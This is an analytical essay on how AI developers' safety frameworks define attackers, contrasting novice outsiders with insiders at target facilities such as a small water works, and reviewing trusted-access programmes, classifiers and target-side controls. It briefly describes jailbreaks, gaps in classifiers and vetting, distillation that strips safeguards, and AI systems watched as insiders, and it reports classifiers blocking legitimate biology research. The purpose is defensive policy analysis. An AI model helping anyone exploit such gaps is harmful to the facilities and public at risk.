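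Safeguards against novices came first. Anthropic introduced its stronger protections, called ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, rated the risk from individuals and small groups with limited resources "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from better-resourced attackers developing new weapons slightly higher, as low with substantial uncertainty. Yet the safeguards it listed against the individuals and small groups included real-time classifiers and vetting, while for the better-resourced attackers it listed only continued monitoring of its models' capabilities. Anthropic said this was because its best model at the time couldn't yet help such attackers. In its July policy, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as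 ASL-3 for the most likely routes to new weapons.

It is also harder to tell when a model has reached an expert threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached the company's threshold for new weapons. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR objects that most of that judgement rested on human tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

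### Hacking: often no particular attacker

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the hacking thresholds of the companies that belong to this industry group. It appeared in February, shortly before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no entry for hacking. The other five companies define the attacker in very different ways:

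| Company | Whose gain counts |
|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person, for example one with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking |
| Google DeepMind | Nobody in particular; the model must add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Nobody in particular; the thresholds are outcomes, such as an automated takeover of a well-protected company network |
| Microsoft | Low- to medium-skilled people for "High"; low-skilled people or well-resourced experts for "Critical" |
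| OpenAI | Nobody in particular; the thresholds mostly concern what the model can automate |

A Frontier Model Forum report concludes that the safety frameworks mainly address low-skilled attackers. They generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though those groups may be able to do the most harm. The report does not settle how to compare many novices who each gain a little with one attacker who gains enough for a very large attack.

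Google DeepMind's wording doesn't specify an attacker, which has the advantage of covering any added harm, including, in principle, harm by an employee of the target. But testers still have to choose which users to test or simulate, and the wording doesn't require them to include an employee.

Several thresholds also specify a well-defended target. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, for instance, requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had decided that the model had reached it.

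That result is important, but in an old plant with wrong drawings, the computers may be badly protected and the hard part may be working out what the equipment does. A test on hardened systems gives little information about that.

### Whose insiders?

In Anthropic's policy, "insider" means someone at the AI developer. In May 2025 the company decided that its ASL-3 security didn't need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Its concern about weapons was that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards. A widely shared jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's refusals, seemed more likely to cause that than theft, and relatively few employees could have stolen a model anyway.

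Anthropic's current policy covers more than theft. It recommends that, once models can automate AI research, every frontier developer make sure that malicious staff, including the chief executive, can't cause a catastrophe by using less restricted internal tools or modifying a model. Anthropic also counts AI systems as insiders in its plans to monitor for worrying behaviour inside the company. OpenAI likewise wants its handling of "Critical" models to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company.

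None of this concerns an operator at a water works, who from the developer's point of view is an ordinary customer.

### Laws and the EU code

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like these were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. It is therefore unsurprising that the rules don't treat insiders at the target as a separate category.

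California's law applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model can create such a risk by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That phrase describes only the help, so assistance to either a novice or a specialist would count. The part on cyberattacks covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which an employee guided the model through every step and corrected it about the local equipment might fall outside that definition, although the complements argument treats this combination of local knowledge and model assistance as the most dangerous.

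The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers models that make it much easier for malicious people to start causing harm, and models that greatly increase the harm they can do. The second category could include models that help an insider or specialist. However, the insider threats discussed in the code are people who could gain access to the developer's own models.

California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks, so the companies' own thresholds still largely determine which attackers anyone tests for. Companies can also keep their own definitions alongside the legal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, says the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

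### Why novices came first

Novices are a good place to start because there are so many of them. Suppose that 10 million people have the basic background for a dangerous project and 300 are leading specialists. Each specialist would have to be about 33,000 times as likely to try as each novice for the two groups to make the same number of attempts. A specialist's attempt is far more likely to succeed, but that advantage would have to be very large to offset the difference in numbers.

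Novices are also easier to test, because internet access gives them a reasonable common baseline, whereas each insider knows different things about a different place. This matters because OpenAI sets thresholds for a risk only if it can build tests that closely track it.

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows how secrecy can keep a risk out of the thresholds. Much of the expertise needed to study nuclear risks is classified, and OpenAI concluded that nobody could study them fully outside a classified setting. It therefore moved them to a list for further research, though it considered them extremely severe. A factory's private facts create a smaller version of the same problem, since a developer who doesn't have them can't test how much they would help an attacker.

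Finally, a model's contribution is easy to see when a novice succeeds. OpenAI requires that a harm be "net new", meaning that people couldn't have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. A biological weapon made by a science graduate with a model's help would clearly qualify, while sabotage by a plant operator might not, since operators could always do that. But OpenAI also counts harm as new if the scale, cost or type of attacker is new, so sabotage by a clerk who couldn't have managed it before might qualify.

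Most insider attacks would still be too small to meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The highest category of losses in the 2005 sabotage study was anything above $10 million. For most workplaces, this difference in scale is probably a better explanation for leaving insiders out than any judgement about how much a model would help them.

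### What a novice test can miss

Novice thresholds can make a model look harmless when it would help an insider a great deal. In the earlier invented example, a novice with the model succeeded only 1.6% of the time, while the model raised an insider's success rate by 54 percentage points. If 75 novices tried the task with the model, there would be about a 30% chance that none succeeded. The researchers would probably report no significant uplift, and they would miss the insider's gain because no insiders took part.

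Using a well-documented task instead would give clearer results for novices, but, as in RAND's hacking trial, it removes the private knowledge altogether.

This often won't matter. If a model helps novices a lot with documented tasks, the developer will add safeguards, and they will apply to insiders as well. I worry more about a model that helps novices only a little. Suppose it raises their success on a documented task from 5% to 10%, because they can't tell good advice from bad. An operator with some engineering training can tell the difference, and improves from 30% to 60%. If the operator also has 90% of the local knowledge, their chance of success at their own plant rises from 27% to 54%. The developer sees the novices' 5-point gain and may decide that the model needs no extra protection, even though it raises the operator's chance of success by 27 points.

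This problem is more serious for cheaper models that developers judge to be below their thresholds than for the strongest hacking models, since OpenAI has already put Astra in its highest category.

Crossing a threshold doesn't guarantee protection against insiders either. Anthropic aimed the ASL-3 restrictions on Claude Opus 4 narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wouldn't cover an operator's questions about a pump, which would look like ordinary work anyway.

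### Few insiders, and employers who can stop them

The usual reply is that insiders are rare and that their employers can control them better than model developers can. An employer knows who its employees are, decides what they can access and can require two people to approve a dangerous change. These controls work whether the employee uses a model, a manual or their own experience. A model developer usually can't tell a malicious operator from a diligent one, and refusing to answer technical questions from everyone in the water industry would do a lot of harm for little benefit.

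Deliberate misuse by insiders is also a small share of recorded data breaches, though the records are poor evidence about sabotage.

But these people are few only within a single workplace. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. If ten people know each one well, that makes half a million people, far more than the few hundred specialists in Anthropic's higher threshold. Each is dangerous mainly to one system, so the possible harm from each is smaller, but a government worried about water supplies in general has to consider all of them.

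Employers' control also has gaps. Former employees remember what they learned on the job even after their badges are cancelled, and more than half of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had already left. A small plant may not have enough staff for two people to approve every change. Employers also can't see what someone asks a model at home.

On balance, the reply is a good reason not to make insiders' gains the main trigger for a developer's safeguards. But it only weakly supports leaving insiders out of the threat model, because a developer that hasn't estimated how much insiders would gain can't tell employers how much to strengthen their controls.

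### A threat model for a poorly documented water works

A threat model states who might cause harm, how, and what limits them. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to state which tools, skills and resources an attack needs and to identify the bottlenecks that a model might remove. It suggests describing attackers on a range from novices to advanced state-style groups. On that range, someone who knows one industrial plant thoroughly but nothing about computers counts as a novice like any other.

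A better entry would record prior skill, private knowledge and access separately, along with how many people are in each position and what it would cost them to get what they lack. The example below uses invented numbers for a small waterworks with incomplete drawings and years of unrecorded repairs.

| Who | Prior skill | Private knowledge | Access | How many | What they lack, and what it costs to get |
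|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice outsider | Little | None | None | Millions | General skill, cheap from a model; local facts and access, expensive |
| Water engineer elsewhere | High | None, but knows what to ask | None | Thousands | Local facts and access, expensive without help from inside |
| Operator | High with the plant, low with software | Nearly all of it | Yes | 10 | Software skill, cheap from a model |
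| Office clerk | Little | Some, and can ask colleagues | Office only | 5 | Engineering, cheap from a model; access to the plant, harder |
| Former contractor | High | Some, possibly out of date | None, if the works cancelled it | 40 | Recent changes and access; cost depends on the works |

The operator is the only person who could easily get everything they lack, so a model probably increases the operator's chance of success the most. But the operator isn't necessarily the most likely attacker, because the table counts people who could try, and hardly any of them would want to. A complete threat model would need a separate estimate of motive, which is much harder to make.

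The table is more useful for working out what a change would do. If the works scans its drawings and repair notes onto the office network, local facts become easier to get for any outsider whose agent gets in, while the operator gains almost nothing. If the works limits what one operator can change alone, the operator is worse off and the novice is hardly affected. Better refusals by the model would mostly affect people who need it to explain the basics.

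A developer could estimate the value of the private knowledge column by running an agent-only version of the earlier boiler trial in a simulated water works. If the private file made little difference, the usual tests without private information would also be a reasonable guide to what insiders could do with the model. If the agent did far better with the file, those tests would understate how much the model could help someone who works there, and the developer could warn water companies before releasing the model.

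## Who should be given access to the strongest models

A company that has worked out who might misuse its models still has to decide who can use them, and for what. It can screen requests, check identities, refuse to serve some countries and keep records. It can also offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public doesn't get. The organisations that attackers might target have controls of their own. Most of these controls work better against some attackers than others:

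| Control | Novice outsider | Specialist outsider | Employee of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Block requests for well-known kinds of dangerous help | Block some requests, but much specialist work looks legitimate | Seldom affect questions about the employee's own workplace |
| Identity checks | Deter people who fear getting caught | Deter the same people, but a real professional passes | Deter the same people, but a real employee passes |
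| Regional limits | Add trouble and cost | Have failed to stop determined groups | Have no effect in a country that the company serves |
| Trusted access | Keeps nearly all of them out | Admits people with good credentials | Admits people whose employer has approval and shares it with them |
| Record-keeping | Helps investigators afterwards | Helps investigators afterwards | Helps most, because there are few suspects |
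| Controls at the target | Make it harder to get in | Make it harder to get in | Limit how much one person can do |

### What Anthropic's classifier left alone

Anthropic built its biology classifier to stop novices from getting information that would help them make known biological weapons. In two of the five biology cases in its September 2026 report, scientists were studying venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or poisons. Anthropic says the classifier left this work "largely unimpeded", as the company had intended.

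The classifier did hinder specialists whose work was closer to a known threat. It blocked a request for help with a grant application about a mosquito-borne virus, and it limited the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. How much help scientists got therefore depended more on their subject than on their skill.

A broader classifier would catch more specialist work, but it would also block more medical research. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards that restricted a wide range of biology questions. It later revised them to block far fewer harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's standard safeguards also cause a lot of friction for some researchers doing beneficial work, as the company acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

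Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, and that trusted user programmes are "the only safe way" to offer frontier biology capabilities. Its cases support the first claim well, but the second goes further than the evidence, because the people in those cases were working scientists who might have looked respectable as applicants. Vetting would have excluded them mainly because of where they worked and who funded their research. They were already breaking Anthropic's regional limits, and one group regained access within days of the company banning its accounts.

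Anthropic doesn't think professional credentials are enough either. It says safe access also requires checking the user's institution and keeping records that can reveal misuse.

### One model under two names

In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is for the general public and blocks or limits help in risky areas. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer restrictions, but users must be approved through either a cybersecurity or a life sciences programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

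Most scientists may lose little by using the public version. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. But these scores are averages over many subjects, so they are a poor guide to how much a virologist would lose if their whole project fell in a restricted area.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate programme for laboratories and other life science organisations.

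| Programme | Who may apply | What the company asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo identification, business registration for organisations, and a description of the security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking it | Also evidence of professional testing and a statement that the organisation does background checks |
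| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Also proof that they are allowed to test such systems; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Information about their security capabilities and planned work |
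| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution |

Individuals who apply to OpenAI for trusted cyber access have to show government identification and pass a "know your customer" check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Among approved users, OpenAI relaxes its ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra only for Red users and keeps them for Blue users.

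Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access to 25, but sets no default limit for Defense Access. On its Team plan, everyone in the organisation gets Defense Access automatically. At a small water works on that plan, the office clerk would have the same access as the person in charge of security. The clerk's access would still be limited, because Defense Access doesn't cover developing attacks and Anthropic forbids physical damage in every tier. But the clerk doesn't need Defense Access, and Anthropic advises larger customers to give such employees no special access.

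Both companies also restrict approved users mainly to their own systems or ones they have permission to test. This is a sensible way to stop an approved user from attacking strangers, but it does less to stop a malicious employee who wants to attack the employer's own systems. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, which would help if the employer enforces it.

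### Vetting admits the people to worry about

If the complements argument is right, vetting by profession lets in many of the people who could do the most harm. A microbiologist with a laboratory is the kind of applicant a biology programme wants, and could also use a model effectively to cause harm. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the person who sent them would have passed any check of profession and institution.

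Vetting is still safer than giving everybody the same capabilities, because open access would admit those specialists too. Suppose, using the invented figures from earlier, that open access would reach 100 malicious novices, who each gain 1.5 percentage points from the model, and one malicious specialist, who gains 9. Open access would then add 1.59 successful attacks on average. Vetting that kept out every novice but admitted the specialist would add 0.09, about 94% fewer.

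But if the specialist's attack would do 20 times as much harm as a novice's, the same vetting prevents less than half of the added harm. The case for vetting by profession is therefore stronger for ordinary hacking than for biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic. In biology, the company also needs to check the project and institution.

The companies can also hold named users to account. Most of the insiders in the 2005 sabotage study tried to cover their tracks, so they presumably cared about getting caught. Records help investigators too, as the timestamps did in the Akhter case. But keeping records for thirty days may not be enough for slow sabotage, which engineers can mistake for ordinary faults, as they did at Maroochy Shire. Some customers are also exempt from Anthropic's record-keeping. And the threat of punishment won't deter someone who expects to die or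 doesn't mind going to prison.

Accountability also depends on whether the model developer has vetted a person or only their employer. In April 2025, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's new identity check verified organisations rather than individual users. A developer that approves a hospital doesn't learn which of the hospital's employees have a grievance.

OpenAI's biology programme deals with this more directly than the others. It asks customers to confirm that they review access periodically, divide sensitive duties between people and do background checks where appropriate. Each customer must also name someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These are good requirements, but customers confirm the controls by ticking boxes on a form. And while a background check would have turned up the Akhter brothers' earlier convictions, it would find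 no record for a first offender.

### Defenders need the tools too

The best argument for giving specialists access is that many of them do defensive work. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If nobody outside the company could use such a model, many such flaws would stay unfixed until somebody else found them.

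But selective access gives a few companies a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or force an applicant to share them, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are reasonable, but acting on them could leave a legitimate defender without help because of the country it is in. Governments can also cut off access. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the US government lifted export controls on the model.

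Some defenders can benefit without unrestricted access to the model. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a service that gives users only certain results from Mythos, such as a flaw or a suggested repair, and requires a person to approve each repair. Anthropic also lets approved security firms use its models for customers who see only the finished work. This arrangement would suit a water utility with no security staff. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* discusses building Mythos into the tools that defenders of hospitals and utilities already use.

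A list of unfixed flaws is itself private local knowledge, and one insider in the 2005 study exploited such a flaw in an attack. A facility that commissions such a list should limit who sees it and fix the worst flaws quickly.

### Is there evidence that vetting works?

Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. This is encouraging, but Fable is open to the public, so its record is evidence about safeguards rather than vetting.

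The Mythos record covers few users and a short time. Anthropic had invited about 200 organisations through Project Glasswing. Even if Anthropic would have caught every case of misuse, finding none among 200 organisations is statistically compatible with misuse by up to about 1.5% of them, or three organisations. It probably wouldn't have caught every case, because a specialist's misuse can look like the work Anthropic approved.

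There is a little evidence about the checks themselves. AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person security publication, got approval for Anthropic's programme in under three and a half hours. That was before the October tiers, and a reviewer may not need long to confirm that a public researcher is real. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and invited them to reapply. It hasn't said whether the fault had let in anyone unsuitable. OpenAI says on its Japanese application page, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse, but expects them to reduce the risk substantially alongside other safeguards.

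The companies could get better evidence fairly cheaply. They could have trusted outsiders apply with false credentials and publish how many were approved. They could also have independent experts review a random sample of approved users' work to get some idea of how much misuse the usual monitoring misses.

### How long a provider's controls last

A provider's controls only matter while attackers need that provider. Once people can run an open-weight model themselves, its developer can't monitor requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI considers this weak protection once the weights are public.

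In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on 70 short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI's August results on its office range fit the upper end of that estimate.

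If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match the hacking ability of Mythos 5.2 between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The estimate also doesn't apply to biology.

Price also matters, especially for novices who want to make many attempts. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched or nearly matched.

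Distillation could shorten the gap. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have used it on a large scale to copy the abilities of its public models, and that the safeguards don't carry over to the copies. Anthropic saw no such attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which weren't public. Restricted access may therefore delay copying as well as direct misuse.

Delaying wider access to the strongest models by a few months is valuable if defenders use the time to fix flaws. But it does little to stop misuse by a boiler operator who lacks only ordinary programming skill, because last year's model might already supply that.

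### What the target can do

The most basic control at the target is least privilege, which means each account can do only what its owner's job requires. A payroll clerk's account shouldn't be able to change the boiler's settings, even if a model can explain them well to the clerk. This also limits an outsider who steals the clerk's password, because an agent using the account would have only the clerk's permissions.

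Least privilege does less about the operator, who has to be able to change the settings. For the most dangerous changes, the employer can require a second person to agree. Suppose that the operator has the insider's values from the earlier invented example, with 0.9 for local knowledge and 0.9 for access:

| | Operator's chance of success without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| No second approval | 24.3% | 72.9% |
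| A second person stops nine attempts in ten | 2.4% | 7.3% |

Even a perfect safeguard on the model could only return the operator's chance of success to 24.3%, its level without the model. A two-person rule that stops nine in ten harmful changes lowers the chance to 7.3%, even with the model's full help. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and a real colleague might approve a change out of trust or without understanding it. A plant with few staff could require a second person only for changes that can wreck equipment, and use physical safety devices that nobody can override from a computer.

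Employers should also cancel people's access as they leave. The figures in the 2005 study imply that at least 28% of the cases involved a former employee whose access the employer hadn't disabled. The Akhter case shows why employers should cut off every account, and change any shared passwords people know, before telling them they have lost their jobs.

Under these controls, extra approvals slow down repairs, and an employee with too little access may be unable to act in an emergency. But an employer can choose where to accept those delays and risks because it knows which valve or database matters most, which a model developer usually doesn't.

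### How much to keep secret

If private local knowledge helps attackers, a site might try to protect itself by keeping fewer records. Anthropic's view that obscurity no longer protects a target is probably too strong for facts that no computer holds, such as the route of a relocated boiler pipe. But a site that leaves those facts unwritten depends on the few people who know them, and one of them may be the attacker.

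Poor documentation hurts defenders too. Wrong drawings would have made it harder for engineers to repair the Israeli food plant after the attack. Secrecy can also keep a repair crew from finding the person who knows the answer, as it did in secret weapons programmes.

Secrecy is most useful for facts that a site can easily change. The Monterrey water utility could have replaced a leaked password in minutes, but it couldn't have rerouted its pipes every time someone photographed a drawing. A site should therefore assume that outsiders will eventually learn its layout, and make sure that knowing the layout isn't enough to cause serious damage.

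Sharing information between defenders raises the same problem. Companies in Project Glasswing asked for confidentiality because they worried that attackers would target them. Anthropic later changed the terms to let them share important findings with other companies, regulators and the public, subject to the usual responsible disclosure norms. Telling others about a flaw is most useful when they run the same software, and safest once a fix is available. A map of one company's network helps hardly anyone else defend themselves, so there is little reason to share it.

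The factory should correct the boiler drawings and give them to everyone who operates or repairs the boiler. It doesn't need to put them on the office network, where the payroll clerk's account, or an agent using it, could open them. A printed set in the boiler house and a restricted digital copy that records who opens it would serve the engineers nearly as well. The engineers also need a copy they can reach when the network is down, since they may need it to respond to an attack on the plant.
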